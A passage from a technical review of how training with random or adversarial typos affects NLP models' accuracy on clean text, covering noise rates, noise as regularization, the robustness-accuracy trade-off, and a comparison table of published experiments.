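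Drawing new errors on each pass helps to prevent this. If a program damages 40 per cent of words once and reuses the result, those words stay damaged throughout training. If it draws new errors on each pass, a given word has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being damaged in ten passes out of ten.

Keeping whole sentences clean also lets a model use the neighbouring words to infer whether a text contains errors. If Karpukhin and colleagues' noise were applied to English, over 60 per cent of the "form"s in training would mean "from", counting only these two words, because the noise would turn some "from"s into "form" and also remove some genuine "form"s. If half of the sentences were instead left clean, a "form" surrounded by ten correctly spelled words would almost certainly be in a clean sentence. The chance that it meant "from" would then fall to 0.6 per cent, even if both meanings fitted the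 context equally well.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training had to include clean sentences, but they give no figures for training without them. None of the experiments covered so far varies only the share of clean sentences, or compares a fixed set of errors with new ones while keeping everything else the same.

The noise rate matters because it teaches a model how likely a word is to be a typo. At a training rate of 2 per cent, the best guess for "form" is "form" unless the context favours "from" by more than five to one. At 50 per cent, the best guess is "from" unless the context favours "form" by more than ten to one. A model trained at a much higher noise rate than that of the text it is used on will therefore change words that were already right.

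Namysl and colleagues come closest to testing the noise rate alone. They trained English name recognisers with different amounts of random noise, always alongside the clean sentences. Every amount improved recognition in text with scanning errors, and rates of 10 to 30 per cent worked best. Scores on clean text mostly held steady or rose, but they fell when the added loss term had five times the weight of the clean loss. The exact noise rate therefore seems to matter little for clean text when training includes a clean copy of every sentence, at least in this task.

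Other evidence on the rate is less direct. In HotFlip's news experiment, Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the characters because this gave the best accuracy on held-out articles, although their main attack could change only 10 per cent. Karpukhin and colleagues also varied the rate when they compared edits, but they give no scores on clean text for that comparison.

### Noise as a smoothness penalty

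Noise can also improve a model's performance on clean data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small random numbers to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising outputs that change steeply. Let $y(x)$ be the network's output, $t$ the right answer and $\xi$ the noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for each input, independent between inputs. Training minimises

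$$\tilde{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]$$

For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the output by its slopes and curvatures at $x$:

$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \sum_i \xi_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}$$

Putting this into the error and averaging over the noise removes the terms with a single $\xi_i$, because its mean is zero, and leaves

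$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + (y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\Big]$$

where $E$ is the error without noise. At the minimum, the output is already very close to the average right answer for each input, so the term with $(y-t)$ nearly vanishes. The remaining term penalises steep slopes. In linear regression the match is exact, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes: noisy inputs have the same effect as ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights small.

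Such a penalty can raise accuracy on new data by stopping a model from fitting accidental details of its training examples. If the penalty is too strong, it also suppresses differences that matter.

The result applies only loosely to characters. Each letter replacement changes the input by a full step, even if replacements are rare, and the changes do not average to zero, because the entry for the original letter can only fall. The output can also jump. In HotFlip's classifier, the word vector closest to that of "loral", a misspelling of "local", was that of "moral". In a subword model, a typo can change the number of input vectors, so there is no slope to penalise.

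A related result survives the move to text better. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe training with noise as averaging the right answers over the noise. For a damaged text $z$ and a squared error, the best output is

$$y^*(z) = \sum_x P(x \mid z)\, t(x)$$

the average answer for all the clean texts $x$ that could have produced $z$, weighted by their probability. The calculation for "form" is an example of this. Reed and colleagues add that training needs many more presentations to average over the noise, which is another reason to draw new errors on every pass.

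### Whether a trade-off is unavoidable

Withstanding every permitted change is a stricter aim than handling typical errors, and pursuing it may itself reduce accuracy on clean text. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has one strong clue that indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak clue is a number with variance 1 and a mean of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. With 10,000 weak clues and $\mu = 0.03$, their average identifies the class more than 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can make the weak clues look typical of the wrong class.

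If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error on clean examples is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

This happens because a shifted example with a correct strong clue looks exactly like an unaltered example of the other class with a misleading one. Those misleading examples make up 5 per cent of the data. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy is wrong on at most a fifth of them, so it is right on at most about a fifth of the shifted examples that look like them. Its robust accuracy is at most 19 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong clue scores 95 per cent with or without the attack. More training data would not help, because the task itself makes the two kinds of example indistinguishable.

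Tsipras and colleagues also trained image classifiers on different amounts of data. Adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many. Including unaltered images in the training did not prevent this drop.

In a related argument from 2019, Hongyang Zhang and colleagues split a model's robust error (100 per cent minus its robust accuracy) into its clean error and the share of inputs that it gets right only until someone alters them. Their training method, TRADES, puts a weight on each part. In Huang and colleagues' film-review experiment, clean error was 20.2 per cent after ordinary training and 25.8 per cent after training with interval bounds, while the second part was 69.5 per cent and 1.1 per cent respectively. The split describes this trade-off but does not prove that clean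 error had to rise.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes Tsipras and colleagues' example, arguing that the altered inputs do not meet its definition of a proper adversarial example. In the case it discusses, both clues indicate the wrong class after the attack, so even a perfect judge would choose that class. The equivalent in text is an edit that leaves a reader unable to recover the original meaning.

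Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods. In four standard image collections, they found that even the closest pairs of differently labelled images, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images, were at least three times as far apart as the largest change attackers are usually allowed. They then proved that, when classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class can be both perfectly accurate and robust. The methods they tested fell short partly because they did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout narrowed that gap for two of them.

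The proof works for any measure of distance, including edit distance. If all texts with different right answers are more than $2k$ edits apart, a text changed by $k$ edits is still closest to its own class. Film reviews with opposite verdicts are rarely a few edits apart, so a conflict there is probably avoidable in principle, although the proof does not provide a way to train a classifier that avoids it. In translation, "application form London" and "application from London" are one swap apart and need different translations, so no system can translate both correctly under every permitted swap.

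### Clean scores in the experiments

The table gives the change on clean text compared with ordinary training. The units differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable between tasks.

| Experiment | Clean text in training | Change on clean text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belinkov and Bisk, French, misspellings | Only words without an entry; fixed errors | −13.8 BLEU | Ambiguity and missing correct spellings |
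| The same, swaps | Mostly short words; fixed errors | −3.5 BLEU | Missing correct spellings |
| The same, middle scrambling | Short words and some others; fixed errors | −0.1 BLEU | Context resolves the ambiguity |
| Heigold and colleagues, letter-based translator | Half of the sentences | −0.1 BLEU | Enough clean text |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | 60% of words; new errors on each pass | −0.7 to +0.3 BLEU | Enough clean words |
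| Ebrahimi and colleagues, French, random edits | Probably little or none | −3.1 BLEU | Missing correct spellings |
| The same, edits chosen by gradient | Clean sentences included | −0.4 BLEU | Enough clean text; no edits that form known words |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, news, chosen flips | Clean articles in each batch | +0.6 points | Smoothing or chance |
| Pruthi and colleagues, random edits | Half of the reviews; one edit in the others | −0.1 points | Very little noise |
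| Jones and colleagues, random edits | One text in five; fixed errors | −3.1 points | Too much fixed noise |
| Namysl and colleagues, noisy examples | A clean copy of every sentence; new errors | −0.3 to +0.6 F1 | Enough clean text; chance |
| Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), BERT | About half of the queries; new typos | 0.000 MRR | Enough clean text |
| Si and colleagues, reading comprehension, RoBERTa-wwm | Half of the examples | −10.5 points | Ambiguity |
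| Huang and colleagues, reviews, interval bounds | A quarter of the final loss weight | −5.6 points | Robustness to every permitted edit |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Charmer | Clean sentences and a consistency loss | −5.2 points | Worst-case training or unequal training time |
| Kojima and colleagues, language models | Half of the documents | At most 1.1 points either way | Outputs tied to the original model's |

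Scores on clean text usually fell by less than one point when the training errors were random and at least half of the text or words stayed clean. Si and colleagues' result is the main exception. Ambiguity can explain it, because every sound-alike they added was itself a valid Chinese character.

The smoothing explanation has weak support in text. HotFlip's improvement is small enough to be chance, and random flips in the same experiment lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. If smoothing were the main effect, small training sets should benefit most, but in Jones and colleagues' experiment the two tasks with only a few thousand training examples, RTE and the paraphrase task MRPC, lost the most, 7.6 and 3.4 points. Four fixed copies of each text may have given the model more misspellings to memorise without showing it enough correct English.

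The trade-off argument best fits training with interval bounds, since training on random typos did not lower the same review classifier's accuracy on clean text. Adversarial training does not always lower clean performance much either. Ebrahimi and colleagues' translator, trained on adversarial examples found with gradients, lost only 0.4 points.
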